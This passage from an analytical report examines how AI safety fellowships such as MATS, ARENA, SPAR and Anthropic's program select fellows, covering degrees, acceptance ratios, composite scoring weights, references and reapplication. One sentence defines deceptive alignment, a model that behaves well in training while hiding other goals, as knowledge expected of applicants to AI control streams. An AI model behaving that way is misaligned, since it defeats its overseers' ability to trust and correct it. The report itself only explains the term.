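ARENA doesn't think the low ratings mean the cohort was weaker. It suggests that the many doctoral students from outside AI safety were especially aware of how much they had to learn. They may also have had less practice, since the cohort's fields included epidemiology and particle physics. The high number of doctorates doesn't by itself explain the low ratings, because the spring 2025 cohort had nearly as many and rated itself at 5.0 for PyTorch and 6.8 for neural networks. That cohort included eight alignment researchers,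 so what people had worked on probably mattered more than the level of their degree. Scores from the coding test would be better evidence than self-ratings.

ARENA treats credentials as evidence of quality when it reports its results. Its first measure of success is whether it attracts "high-quality participants", and its summaries count doctorates and experienced engineers as part of the evidence that it does. In 2024 ARENA said the ten engineers had worked at "top companies". This shows which facts ARENA expected readers, including its funders, to find persuasive, but not that selectors gave points for a famous employer. ARENA withheld some details of its selection process that year to avoid problems in later rounds.

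LASR Labs looks for machine-learning engineering experience, quantitative and research ability, and clear communication. It sets no fixed requirement for experience, but expects successful applicants to have some of the experience it lists, such as research in a relevant field, research or machine-learning work in industry, or a finished or unfinished PhD. An undergraduate with a strong research project or an engineer who has never published could meet that description.

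LASR Labs says its past participants have ranged from current undergraduates to engineers with a decade at Google and people with PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. This range is consistent with its criteria, but it doesn't show how many participants had each background, so applicants would learn more about their chances from an average. LASR Labs probably chose examples from the extremes because they are more encouraging. They appear in a call for applications, where it also urges people not to rule themselves out too early.

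SPAR's statement that many fellows have no research experience has the same weakness. It is believable, because SPAR began with students in mind. In spring 2023 it had about a dozen projects, and SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* describes mentors who guided teams of undergraduates and could be as selective as they liked. Mentors still choose whom to admit, and SPAR now has well over a hundred projects, so its general criteria reveal little about what any one mentor wants.

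ARENA reports how many people apply, but not their degrees. The selection ratio for its eighth round would be about 1.8 if about a quarter of applicants were at doctoral level, as in MATS's pool for several recent cohorts, and about 1 if the share were closer to half.

### Technical and policy places

Most of these figures describe technical people. ARENA tests every applicant's programming, and LASR Labs looks for experience in machine learning, so a lawyer or economist who doesn't code has little chance at either. SPAR has places for non-technical applicants too, since over 30 of the 80 or so projects it offered in autumn 2025 were on AI policy.

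According to SPAR, mentors of technical projects often look for a background in subjects such as computer science, maths or biology, while policy mentors often look for subjects such as law, economics or international relations. Technical mentors typically also want strong coding and an understanding of how models behave, and policy mentors value polished writing. SPAR advises people interested in policy to write a class paper on the subject or start a blog, which gives mentors work they can judge directly, as a work test does.

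Programs may offer more non-technical places in future. Kairos argued in April 2026 that AI safety had a greater shortage of generalists who can run projects and organisations than of researchers. It has launched a residency for these generalists, and MATS has added a track for founders and people who build up the field. For these places, machine learning degrees will probably matter less, and experience running projects or organisations will probably matter more.

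### Universities and recruitment

None of ARENA's reports on these five rounds breaks fellows down by university. LASR Labs names Google as a past employer of its participants in its call for applications, but doesn't name the universities they attended.

A student's university can affect their chances before they apply. Kairos also runs Pathfinder, which funds and advises the organisers of student groups on AI safety. Kairos says it supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025. Students at those universities are more likely to hear about SPAR, to have friends who have done it and to know what mentors want. Kairos now plans to start more groups at "top universities". Those groups could increase the share of fellows who come from well-known universities, even if mentors ignore where applicants studied.

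ARENA advertises mainly on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and through AI safety groups and its own mailing list so that most applicants will already know something about AI safety. This fits its first criterion, but a capable engineer with no contacts in the field may never see the advertisement.

Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database that could make taking part in one program a stronger credential for the next. Organisations can use it to share information about program participants and job applicants who consent, and people can see their own profiles, add to them or opt out. Kairos hopes that employers and other programs will use it to find candidates, and that it might eventually support a single application system for several research programs. Selectors could then find a fellow from a little-known university more easily than someone whom every program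 had rejected.

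## Who gets into the fellowships run by AI companies?

Unlike ARENA, Anthropic does not publish counts of its fellows' degrees and jobs, and it gives no breakdown by university. The evidence on company fellowships is mainly what the companies ask for in applicants, plus a few figures on what Anthropic's fellows did after the program.

### From one pilot to five tracks

Anthropic announced its fellowship program in 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, who would work full-time for six months from March 2025 on a stipend of $2,100 a week. The program was mainly meant to help mid-career technical professionals move into AI safety, but Anthropic invited people at any career stage to apply. It hoped every fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

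By 2026 Anthropic had shortened the fellowship to four months and was running several cohorts a year. For the May and July cohorts, it advertised separate safety and security programs and asked people to apply to only one. The January 2027 round has five tracks: safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. At least two of these are not obviously safety research, so future figures for the whole program may be less useful for learning who enters the safety field.

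The advertised audience has also become broader. USC Viterbi recommended the January round to recent and soon-to-be graduates, especially students finishing in December. A university careers office would stress what suits its own students, so this doesn't show that Anthropic has lost interest in mid-career engineers. The pay has become more attractive to them, rising from the equivalent of about $109,000 a year in the pilot to about $200,000 in 2026, when the stipend was $3,850 a week.

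Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, who must live in the United States, the UK or Canada during the program and have permission to work there. MATS does sponsor visas, so a very able engineer without that permission may have a chance at MATS but not at Anthropic.

### What does Anthropic ask for?

Anthropic tells applicants that it cares "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials". It adds: "You don't need a PhD, prior ML experience, or published papers." (ML is machine learning.)

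The pilot's criteria gave more prominence to credentials. Anthropic listed several ways for applicants to show technical excellence, including experience in machine learning or software engineering, substantial open-source projects, and outstanding performance in a technical field. Its examples of outstanding performance were competition awards and "education from a top program".

Anthropic left that example out of its adverts for the 2026 cohorts. It required applicants to be fluent in Python and asked for a strong background in a field such as computer science, mathematics, physics or cybersecurity. Experience with machine-learning research, language models or open-source software was an advantage. The new wording gives less encouragement to people whose only strength is a degree from a famous university, though reviewers may still notice where applicants studied.

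In early 2026, Anthropic's selection process began with an application and a reference check, followed by technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. For the economics and policy track in January 2027, Anthropic describes an application, assessments and interviews, and says it may ask for references later. Asking later is better for applicants with no contacts in the field, because they can show their ability before they need someone to vouch for them.

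Anthropic's job adverts end with general policies for permanent staff, including a requirement for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. In early 2026, the company said that the visa and location policies didn't apply to fellows, but it didn't mention the degree requirement. Its economics and policy advert makes clear that none of the general policies apply to fellows.

### Fellowships for senior people

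Anthropic asks for credentials in some of its newer programs. In *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, an advert for a four-month fellowship starting in January 2027, the company seeks experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Applicants need a PhD in one of those fields, finished or in progress, or equivalent research experience. Fellows will test and improve how well Claude reasons in their subject.

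Anthropic's Residency for established technical leaders lasts six weeks to six months and doesn't require a background in machine learning. Anthropic argues that as models improve, research depends more on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields are often already good at both. If Anthropic applied the same reasoning to its main fellowship, experienced researchers would gain an advantage over people whose main strength is fast coding.

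The table gives Anthropic's pay as a weekly rate.

| Program | Background requested | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows pilot, 2025 | Strong technical background; education at a top program among the examples of evidence | $2,100 |
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | Strong technical background; fluent Python | $3,850 |
| Anthropic economics and policy track, January 2027 | No minimum degree | $4,615 |
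| Anthropic conceptual reasoning fellowship, January 2027 | PhD held or in progress, or equivalent research experience | about $5,800–$9,600 |
| Anthropic Residency | Professor, technical founder or staff-level engineer | about $6,700–$9,600 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, September 2026 | Research ability, technical judgment and execution; references | not given |

An economist could fit either the economics and policy track or the conceptual reasoning fellowship. The second pays at least a quarter more, and Anthropic asks its applicants for a doctorate or the equivalent. The company's statement about credentials therefore describes its main fellowship, not its whole approach to recruiting researchers.

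### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. It invited applications from researchers, engineers and practitioners in fields including computer science, social science, cybersecurity and privacy. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce substantial work, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark (a standard test for AI models). They get a stipend and computing support but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

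OpenAI said it would prioritise research ability, technical judgment and execution over "specific credentials". It also required reference contacts, but didn't say whether a former manager or professor would do or whether it favours people it recognises, which would be a bigger obstacle for applicants.

OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. It has not published the number of applications or the backgrounds of the people it chose.

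Google DeepMind's safety researchers mentor newcomers through MATS. One stream, based in London, has a mentor from DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team and offers projects on why AI agents misbehave and how to detect it. MATS runs the application process, so its cohort figures include the people DeepMind researchers mentor this way, but it does not break those figures down by mentor's employer. Anthropic researchers also mentor through MATS, which gives applicants a second route to them.

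### Why a list of fields gives no shares

Anthropic describes its fellows' backgrounds only in general terms, saying that it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and other quantitative fields. It does not say how many came from each field or how far along they were in their careers. It also does not define "successful", which could mean finishing the program, publishing a paper or getting a job.

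Under the statement, a background in physics doesn't rule an applicant out. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, an article on the technology careers site Built In, goes further and calls the program a way into the industry for people from a wide range of academic and professional backgrounds. That fairly describes who may apply, but nobody has published figures showing whether the people admitted are equally varied.

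A count of degrees based on fellows' papers would miss the roughly one-third of Anthropic's fellows who have not published work from the program. It would also overstate the share with doctorates if fellows with more research training publish sooner. A count from MATS's alumni pages would have gaps too.

### Papers and jobs

Anthropic has published more about results than about backgrounds, though its figures cover different groups and measure slightly different things.

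| Group of fellows | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort | over 80% produced papers | over 40% joined full-time |
| "Previous cohorts", as of early 2026 | over 80% produced papers | over 40% received a full-time offer |
| More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | over 65% published work | — |
| "Past cohorts", as of autumn 2026 | — | over 35% joined full-time |

The first two rows may describe the same people. In one announcement for the 2026 rounds, Anthropic attributed the 80% and 40% figures to the first cohort, but in a job advert for the same rounds it attributed them to previous cohorts in general. Anthropic later attributed the 80% figure, which is about papers, to only "one of our earlier cohorts", according to a notice for graduate students on the University of Chicago website that repeats Anthropic's description of the program.

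The job figures also don't all measure the same thing, since some people turn down offers. If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 members, "over 40%" means that at least five people joined from a cohort of 10, or at least seven from a cohort of 15. One person more or less would change the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, so the later figure of 35% doesn't show that fellows' prospects have worsened. The later figure is also more useful because it covers several cohorts. For 200 fellows, it would mean more than 70 hires, or fewer if Anthropic excluded people still in the program from the calculation.

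The fall from 80% to 65% is also hard to interpret, because producing a paper and publishing work are different measures. Papers often appear months after a fellowship ends, so if the 200 include recent fellows, some haven't had time to publish. Standards may also have slipped as the program grew, but these two figures aren't enough to establish that.

Even at the lower hiring rate, the fellowship is an important route into Anthropic. Anthropic said in a job advertisement for the program's lead that the fellowship and similar collaborations had recently led to most of its Alignment Science team's papers and new hires. Kidd said in January 2026 that the team was tripling in size each year. The preferences that shape the choice of fellows will therefore also affect who joins the permanent staff. Anthropic doesn't report results by background, so it is unclear whether fellows with PhDs publish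 more or get more offers.

### Does "no PhD required" mean that a PhD doesn't help?

Anthropic has not published an acceptance rate. Kidd, who runs a different program, said from memory in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution that it was "like 2%", and put this down partly to the company's famous name. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) gives about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, a figure taken from a post on LessWrong, an online forum. The two estimates are close, but they could easily come from the same rumour. They still suggest that the great majority of applicants are rejected, including many who meet every stated requirement.

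When a fellowship admits only a few percent of applicants, its eligibility rules are a poor guide to who gets in. Imagine that 2,000 people apply for 40 places at a fellowship that doesn't require a PhD, and 500 of them have one or are studying for one. If selectors admit 2% of each group, ten fellows will be from the doctoral group. If they admit 5% of the doctoral group and 1% of the others, 25 will be, and doctoral applicants will have been five times as likely to get in.

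Strong competition also magnifies small advantages. Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve, and a PhD adds a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average applicant to about the 60th percentile. If a third of applicants without PhDs score high enough to get in, otherwise similar applicants with PhDs are about 1.3 times as likely to get in. If only 2% of those without PhDs score high enough, applicants with PhDs are nearly 1.8 times as likely to get in. A preference too slight for any one reviewer to notice could therefore change the make-up of a very selective program.

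Anthropic's claim to care more about execution than credentials is stronger than its eligibility rule, because it concerns how selectors weigh applicants and not just who can apply. But even if the claim is sincere, most fellows could still have doctoral training, since that training also prepares people for the assessments. People without a PhD have good reason to believe Anthropic and apply, but the claim doesn't imply that most of their competitors also lack one.

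## Does a higher degree raise the chance of admission?

People with doctoral training may have a modest advantage in getting into MATS, but the published figures are also consistent with no advantage. An estimate is possible only for MATS, because ARENA, SPAR, LASR Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI publish nothing about their applicants' degrees. Even for MATS, the full breakdowns of applicants and fellows cover different cohorts.

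### From shares to acceptance rates

We can't tell whether a doctorate helps applicants get in without knowing what share of applicants have one. We therefore use the selection ratio, which is a group's share of fellows divided by its share of applicants.

The ratio also equals the group's acceptance rate divided by the overall acceptance rate. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants have doctorates, and so do four of the ten people admitted. Dividing the shares gives 40% / 20% = 2, and dividing the acceptance rates gives 20% / 10% = 2. But the overall rate includes the doctoral applicants themselves. Six of the other 80 applicants get in, a rate of 7.5%, so an applicant with a doctorate is about 2.7 times as likely to get in as one without.

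### Applicants' degrees

The May 2026 MATS analysis gives the education levels of applicants to five cohorts.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Sum of the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
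| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

Applicants' formal qualifications rose up to cohort 9.0, which contradicts the analysis's text. The rise is larger than chance would normally produce in pools of about 1,200 people.

The sharp drop in doctoral applicants in cohort 10.0 is probably due to record-keeping, since the table omits applicants whose education entry is blank. By the table's figures, doctoral applicants fell from about 360 to 180 while the pool grew by 70%. The bachelor's and master's shares hardly changed, so most of the omitted applicants are probably at doctoral level. The true doctoral share could be anywhere from 8% to 33%, too wide a range to use in a selection ratio.

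### A ratio for winter 2023–24

The closest comparison uses fellows from one cohort and applicants to the next. According to Rocket and colleagues, 28% of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, or about 18 people, had a PhD or were studying for one. Of the applicants to the next cohort, 20% were at doctoral level. This gives a selection ratio of 28 / 20 = 1.4.

If the 429 winter applicants had the same mix of degrees as the next pool, about 86 were at doctoral level. MATS would then have admitted 21% of them and 13% of everyone else. This apparent advantage amounts to about five people, since MATS admitted 18 people at doctoral level and would have admitted about 13 if the acceptance rates had been equal.

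Because the group is small, the 95% confidence interval for the doctoral share of fellows is wide, from about 19% to 41%. Dividing by 20%, the doctoral share of applicants, gives a ratio between roughly 0.9 and 2. The data are therefore consistent both with no preference for doctoral applicants and with their getting in at twice the average rate. The figures for fellows and applicants also come from different cohorts, which adds uncertainty. The doctoral share of applicants rose in each of the following three cohorts. If it was already rising, it was below 20% in the winter pool, and the ratio was higher than 1.4.

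The calculation also assumes that MATS counted doctorates the same way for applicants and fellows. If the applicant table includes only finished doctorates, the right figure for fellows is the 10% who held a PhD. The ratio then falls to 0.5, and a doctorate would appear to reduce an applicant's chances.

The table doesn't show how students were classified, but most undergraduates were probably counted under "bachelor's". Only 2% of applicants are in the lowest category, "no college", yet undergraduates made up about 17% of the winter cohort and so were probably common among applicants too. The table's four levels also match those in the winter retrospective, which classified students by the degree they were studying for. If the table classifies doctoral students in the same way, 1.4 is the better estimate.

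### Why Kidd's 15% seems to point the other way

Kidd said in January 2026 that about 15% of fellows had PhDs. Among applicants, 27% of the summer 2025 pool and 28% of the winter 2026 pool were at doctoral level. The share among fellows is just over half the share among applicants, as if applicants with doctorates got in at about half the average rate.

But this comparison probably counts only finished PhDs among fellows, and both finished and unfinished ones among applicants. A fair comparison would add doctoral students to Kidd's 15%. If they made up 13% of fellows, the total would be 28% and the ratio would be 1. Their share was 10% in summer 2023 and 18% the following winter, so the direction of the effect depends on the current share, which MATS hasn't published for any recent cohort.

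### What matched data would look like

Testing this requires the education level of everyone who applied to a cohort, classified the same way for each person, and how far each applicant got in the selection process. MATS seems to have this information. Its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses education level as one of the measures to predict fellows' later ratings in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0.

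MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* already has this kind of table for gender. In summer 2026, 8.3% of 918 men and 7.0% of 430 women received an offer or a place on the waiting list. A table by degree would be much more informative than any ratio that combines different cohorts. Cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 together had about 3,600 applicants, roughly 970 of them at doctoral level. If MATS admitted about 8% of applicants, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than two percentage points between the admission rates of doctoral applicants and the rest.

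The comparison would also have to account for which tracks and streams people applied to. In summer 2026, 6.4% of people who chose the empirical track got an offer, compared with 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy, though applicants could choose several tracks. Acceptance also varied within the empirical track. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* reports that interpretability streams ranked 6.8% of their applicants, while streams on AI control and oversight ranked 9.4%.

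Those differences could hide an advantage or create a false one. Suppose three quarters of doctoral applicants chose interpretability and a quarter chose control, while everyone else did the reverse. Even if mentors ignored degrees, they would rank about 7.5% of doctoral applicants and 8.8% of the others. Doctoral applicants would seem disadvantaged only because a larger share of them had chosen streams that were harder to enter.

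MATS could separate the effect of a degree from that of research experience by comparing applicants with and without doctorates who have similar research scores. But if the grader gave people higher research scores because of their degrees, this comparison would miss that part of the advantage. To avoid this, someone would need to score the research without seeing the rest of the CV.

### How MATS chose fellows for summer 2026

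Without matched data, the best evidence on how selection treats degrees is the process itself. Central review, which MATS had tried in part for cohort 9.0, covered every applicant in summer 2026. The stages, with counts from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, were:

1. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose tracks. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard and recommended streams for the others. This removed 212 of 2,203 applicants, or about 10%.
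2. A language model graded the remaining applicants' materials against written rubrics. On the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into a composite score and sent the highest scorers forward. Across all tracks, 1,187 people left at this stage, more than at any other.
3. The remaining 804 people applied to particular streams. Mentors reviewed them, often through interviews or work tests, and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

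Elsewhere the analysis gives a figure of about 600 people who reached the mentors. That figure may refer mainly to the empirical track, which accounts for 638 of the 804. The other tracks had their own rubrics. For policy and strategy and for technical governance, MATS assessed analytical communication instead of the technical skill it assessed for the empirical track.

A low composite score didn't always end an application, so a person whose CV scored poorly could still get in, but the routes were narrow. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 people who reached mentors because their coding scores were in the top tenth, and 133 whom MATS sent forward because the language model had recommended them for particular streams. Mentors ranked five of the 14. Leaving aside a stream with its own process, they ranked 11% of the people sent forward on the model's recommendation,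 compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who reached them. MATS cut another 892 empirical applicants at the second stage without making either exception, and mentors ranked none of them.

### The composite score

MATS calculated the composite score as follows:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

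The composite score runs from 0 to 4, and its formula doesn't include an applicant's degree or university. Relevance is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they want, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

The relevance multiplier can disadvantage people with long academic careers. Suppose a particle physicist with a PhD scores 4 for research skills, but the grader considers the work distant from the stream. Research adds 0.50 × 4 × 0.60 = 1.2 points to the physicist's composite. A recent graduate who scores 3 for research directly related to the stream gets 1.5 points. To catch up, the physicist would have to score almost a full point higher on technical execution. Someone with a doctorate in AI safety would lose nothing to the multiplier, so the formula may treat two people with the same level of degree very differently.

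MATS chose the weights by judgment. Its *Are the composite weights right?* uses a statistical model to estimate which weights would best predict whom mentors ranked. The model uses data on 480 applicants who reached mentors and had scores for all five components. Mentors ranked 65 of them.

| Component | MATS's weight | Weight that best fits mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 50% | 57% |
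| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

Mentors seem to have given more weight to research and mathematics than the formula did. Doctoral students in technical fields often have much practice in both, so mentors' choices may have favoured academics a little more. The zero for machine-learning engineering is less clear, because people who are good at it are often good at software engineering and mathematics too, and the effects of skills that occur together are hard to separate in a model.

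The exact weights made little difference. The AUC here is the chance that an applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than one they didn't. It was 0.67 with MATS's weights, 0.71 with the fitted weights, and 0.67 or 0.68 with equal weights for all five components. With only 65 ranked applicants, these differences are well within the margin of error. Fitted weights also tend to perform better on the applicants they were fitted to than on new ones.

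### How well does the score predict mentors' choices?

According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 people who chose the empirical track, but 0.68 among the 791 who reached mentors. The first figure is too high as a measure of how far mentors agreed with the score, because MATS used the score to decide who reached them, so most people with low scores had no chance of being ranked.

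| Composite score, empirical track | Reached mentors | Ranked by mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 1% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 3% |
| Middle fifth | 31% | 3% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8% |
| Highest fifth | almost 100% | 29% |

Between 16% and 31% of the people in the lowest three fifths reached mentors, although according to the text beside these figures they essentially never did. These fifths included 22 of the 147 people whom mentors ranked. Still, someone in the top fifth was more than three times as likely to be ranked as someone in the fourth, so the language model's grading strongly affected who got in.

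MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends relying on the score even more, by rejecting everyone below roughly the 30th or 40th percentile of those who would otherwise reach mentors. It argues that these people have almost no chance, but its table shows that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next and 30% of the third. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed about 32 of the 130 people in the table whom mentors ranked.

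Faulty data may explain some of the unevenness. Every applicant has an empirical composite score, including people who never chose that track. The 14 lowest-scoring applicants who advanced in the normal way average only 0.06 out of 4. The analysis gives the cutoff as zero but describes a group averaging 2.12 as below it. If MATS recorded missing scores as zeros, that would explain these oddities, and some capable people would be in the lowest tenth by mistake. The composite might then predict mentors' choices better than an AUC of 0.68 suggests. MATS would need to correct the scores before using them to justify a higher cutoff.

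Many mentors used their own criteria once they had the applications. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the central score with 25 streams' rankings of the applicants they wanted. The correlation ranged from −0.60 to 0.88 across streams and was negative in seven. Most streams ranked ten people or fewer, so chance could produce much of this spread. It is still hard to infer from the central formula how any one mentor treated degrees.

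### Where credentials can still matter

The language model that graded CVs could reward a doctorate indirectly. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* explains that the model rated each of an applicant's skills or topics as "familiar" if they had come across it, "applied" if they had used it in a project or job, or "expert" if they had substantial experience backed by evidence such as publications or leadership.

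Doctoral students have several years, a supervisor and a strong incentive to publish, so they have a better chance of reaching the top level. An engineer who led a major project could also reach it, but one who did equally difficult work at a company that keeps its research private might have little to show. A grader that rewards papers isn't giving points for the degree itself, but that difference may not matter much to an applicant deciding whether to do a PhD.

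In the previous cohort, winter 2026, human reviewers scored applicants' publication records separately, along with research independence, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. The 2026 composite has no separate term for publications, so they probably count towards research skills. The May 2026 MATS analysis recommended that reviewers keep considering publication records in autumn 2026.

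A university's name could also affect the grades if the language model sees it. MATS could check this by grading the same CVs twice, changing only the university, but it hasn't published such a test. Mentors could be influenced too, by what they read in an application and by the references they see at the final stage.

In its guide for applicants, MATS presents a degree mainly as a way to gain experience. It suggests a master's or PhD in AI safety "with a strong supervisor", alongside research programs and independent projects. This fits the composite formula, in which relevant research matters more than the resulting qualification.

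MATS describes the summer 2026 review as partially blinded, meaning that some information was hidden from reviewers, but doesn't say what information or from which reviewers. Hiding names could reduce bias by gender or ethnicity while leaving universities visible. Hiding universities would be more relevant to credentials, but a list of papers or a professor's reference could still reveal a lot about where someone had studied.

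MATS compared outcomes only by gender and race, so the published results can't show whether blinding changed how degrees affected selection. The confidence intervals for men and women overlap in every cohort from 7.0 to 10.0, so the new process had no obvious effect on the gender gap. MATS uses double-blind review, in which neither side knows the other's identity, when fellows apply for the program's extension. These reviewers assess work from the first 12 weeks, after MATS has chosen the cohort.

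## What counts for more than a degree?

Kidd says finished research, a strong reference and demonstrated skill matter most for getting into MATS. The May 2026 analysis only partly supports this. Applicants with stronger references and test results were more likely to be selected, but none of these measures distinguishes successful from unsuccessful applicants well. MATS has not published the same analysis for degrees, so they can't be compared directly with references and test results.

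### What do mentors want?

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the most important signals are those that take a lot of effort to earn, such as good research, a finished product to show for it, and a reference from someone important. Applicants to experimental streams should also be able to pass a coding test without AI help. He also recommended that people take part in other programs first to strengthen their CVs. In its own advice, MATS asks for commitment to its mission, a relevant track record and "credible references". It encourages people to publish their findings partly because this helps them get references.

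Broad knowledge of the field seems to matter less. Kidd said that selection doesn't emphasise it much, mostly because mentors don't ask for it, and that this may be a weakness. Some streams are exceptions. An applicant who wants to work on controlling untrusted AI systems would be at a serious disadvantage if they had never heard of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding other goals.

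In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024), an applicant who interviewed with twelve mentors and received offers from five wrote that mentors asked mainly about two earlier research projects. They showed little interest in the applicant's software engineering or more conceptual work. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's own interests counted for much more than other experience. Receiving five offers was unusual, though, and someone with less research experience might have had very different interviews.

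### How well does each signal predict selection?

The table gives AUCs for predicting who was ranked in summer 2026. The right-hand column covers the 791 people on the empirical track who reached mentors, excluding anyone without a result.

| Signal | All applicants | Those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 0.82 (empirical track) | 0.68 |
| Research-taste test | — | 0.63 |
| All information about referees' fields | — | 0.63 |
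| Theory-of-change score | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| CodeSignal test | — | 0.61 |
| Length of involvement in AI safety | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Having a referee at an AI safety organisation | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Number of kinds of involvement in AI safety | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The 0.58 is calculated from published counts. All the other figures come directly from the analysis.

Most of these signals add little predictive value to the composite score. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tested adding them one at a time. The first part of the research-taste test helped most, but it raised the AUC by only 0.05, which was within the margin of error. The CodeSignal score raised it by 0.01.

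The AUCs in this table measure agreement with mentors' choices. Mentors could see some of the information, such as references, so a signal may predict their choices because they relied on it.

### Coding scores

In winter 2023–24, 40% of the people MATS accepted had perfect CodeSignal scores, compared with 15% of applicants, so people with perfect scores got in at about 2.7 times the average rate.

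But MATS didn't have the resources to test everyone, so the percentages presumably cover only people whom mentors already considered promising. They don't show how much a perfect score would have helped someone whose application hadn't impressed a mentor.

A perfect score didn't guarantee a place. One mentor turned down two applicants, one with a perfect score and one with a nearly perfect score, then told MATS in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

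In 2026 the coding test predicted mentors' choices only modestly, with an AUC of 0.61 among 676 people. Most of these people had already passed a screen based on a composite score that included software engineering, so the weakest programmers were less likely to be among them. The result therefore doesn't prove that mentors cared less about coding than before. It also doesn't show whether good coders do better work once admitted.

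### References

Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were 12.4 percentage points more likely to be ranked, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* Applicants could name two referees, and an AI model sorted the referees by where they worked.

| Referee's workplace | Applicants with one | Ranked, with | Ranked, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
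| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| AI or machine-learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

MATS writes beside these figures that applicants with government and policy references are less likely to be ranked, but the table shows that they are more likely to be. Only references from other industries go with a lower chance of being ranked. This could be a disadvantage for software engineers outside AI, whose managers are the obvious people to ask for a reference.

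The 12.4-point gap is slightly too large because the group without an AI safety referee includes 412 people who had no categorised referee. Mentors ranked only three of them, and many had probably left the process before giving references. Among applicants with at least one categorised referee, mentors ranked 19.6% of those with an AI safety referee and 8.9% of those without one, a gap of 10.7 points.

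The advantage of having an AI safety referee hardly weakened once applicants reached mentors. In the whole pool, 26% of ranked people had such a referee, compared with 10% of everyone else, a difference of 16 percentage points. An AUC of 0.57 at the mentor stage implies a difference of about 14 points. The references themselves may have influenced mentors, or people with such referees may have had strengths that the composite score missed.

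Such a reference is far from essential, however. Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 140 had no referee at an AI safety organisation.

### Applying again

About a quarter of applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of these 567 people, compared with 6.2% of 1,633 first-time applicants. Among people on the empirical track who reached mentors, they ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers. Returning applicants were therefore 2.4 times as likely to be ranked overall and 1.8 times as likely in this smaller group, although the gap was larger there, at 11 percentage points rather than 9.

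Returning applicants to MATS's empirical track seem to have gained slightly more of their advantage after reaching mentors than before, although MATS concludes that they gained most of it at the earlier stages. About 49% of returning applicants reached mentors, compared with 31% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. At the next stage the ratio was 1.8. The two groups who reached mentors had similar average composite scores, 2.51 and 2.44, so mentors apparently valued something in returning applicants that the score didn't capture.

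Returning applicants may have done more research since their last attempt, met people in the field or learned how to write a better application. They are also self-selected, since someone who nearly got in has more reason to reapply than someone who failed at the first stage. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, so it can't yet use how far each person got last time to separate these explanations.

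The 15.2% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a typical rejected applicant. Still, reapplying seems sensible for people whose work has improved. MATS says that earlier applications don't count against anyone and that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

### Tests of research judgment and views on risk

MATS also tried to measure applicants' research taste, meaning their judgment about which questions are worth pursuing and how. It had them assess a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. Mentors could choose whether to use this test, and 393 of the applicants who reached them took it.

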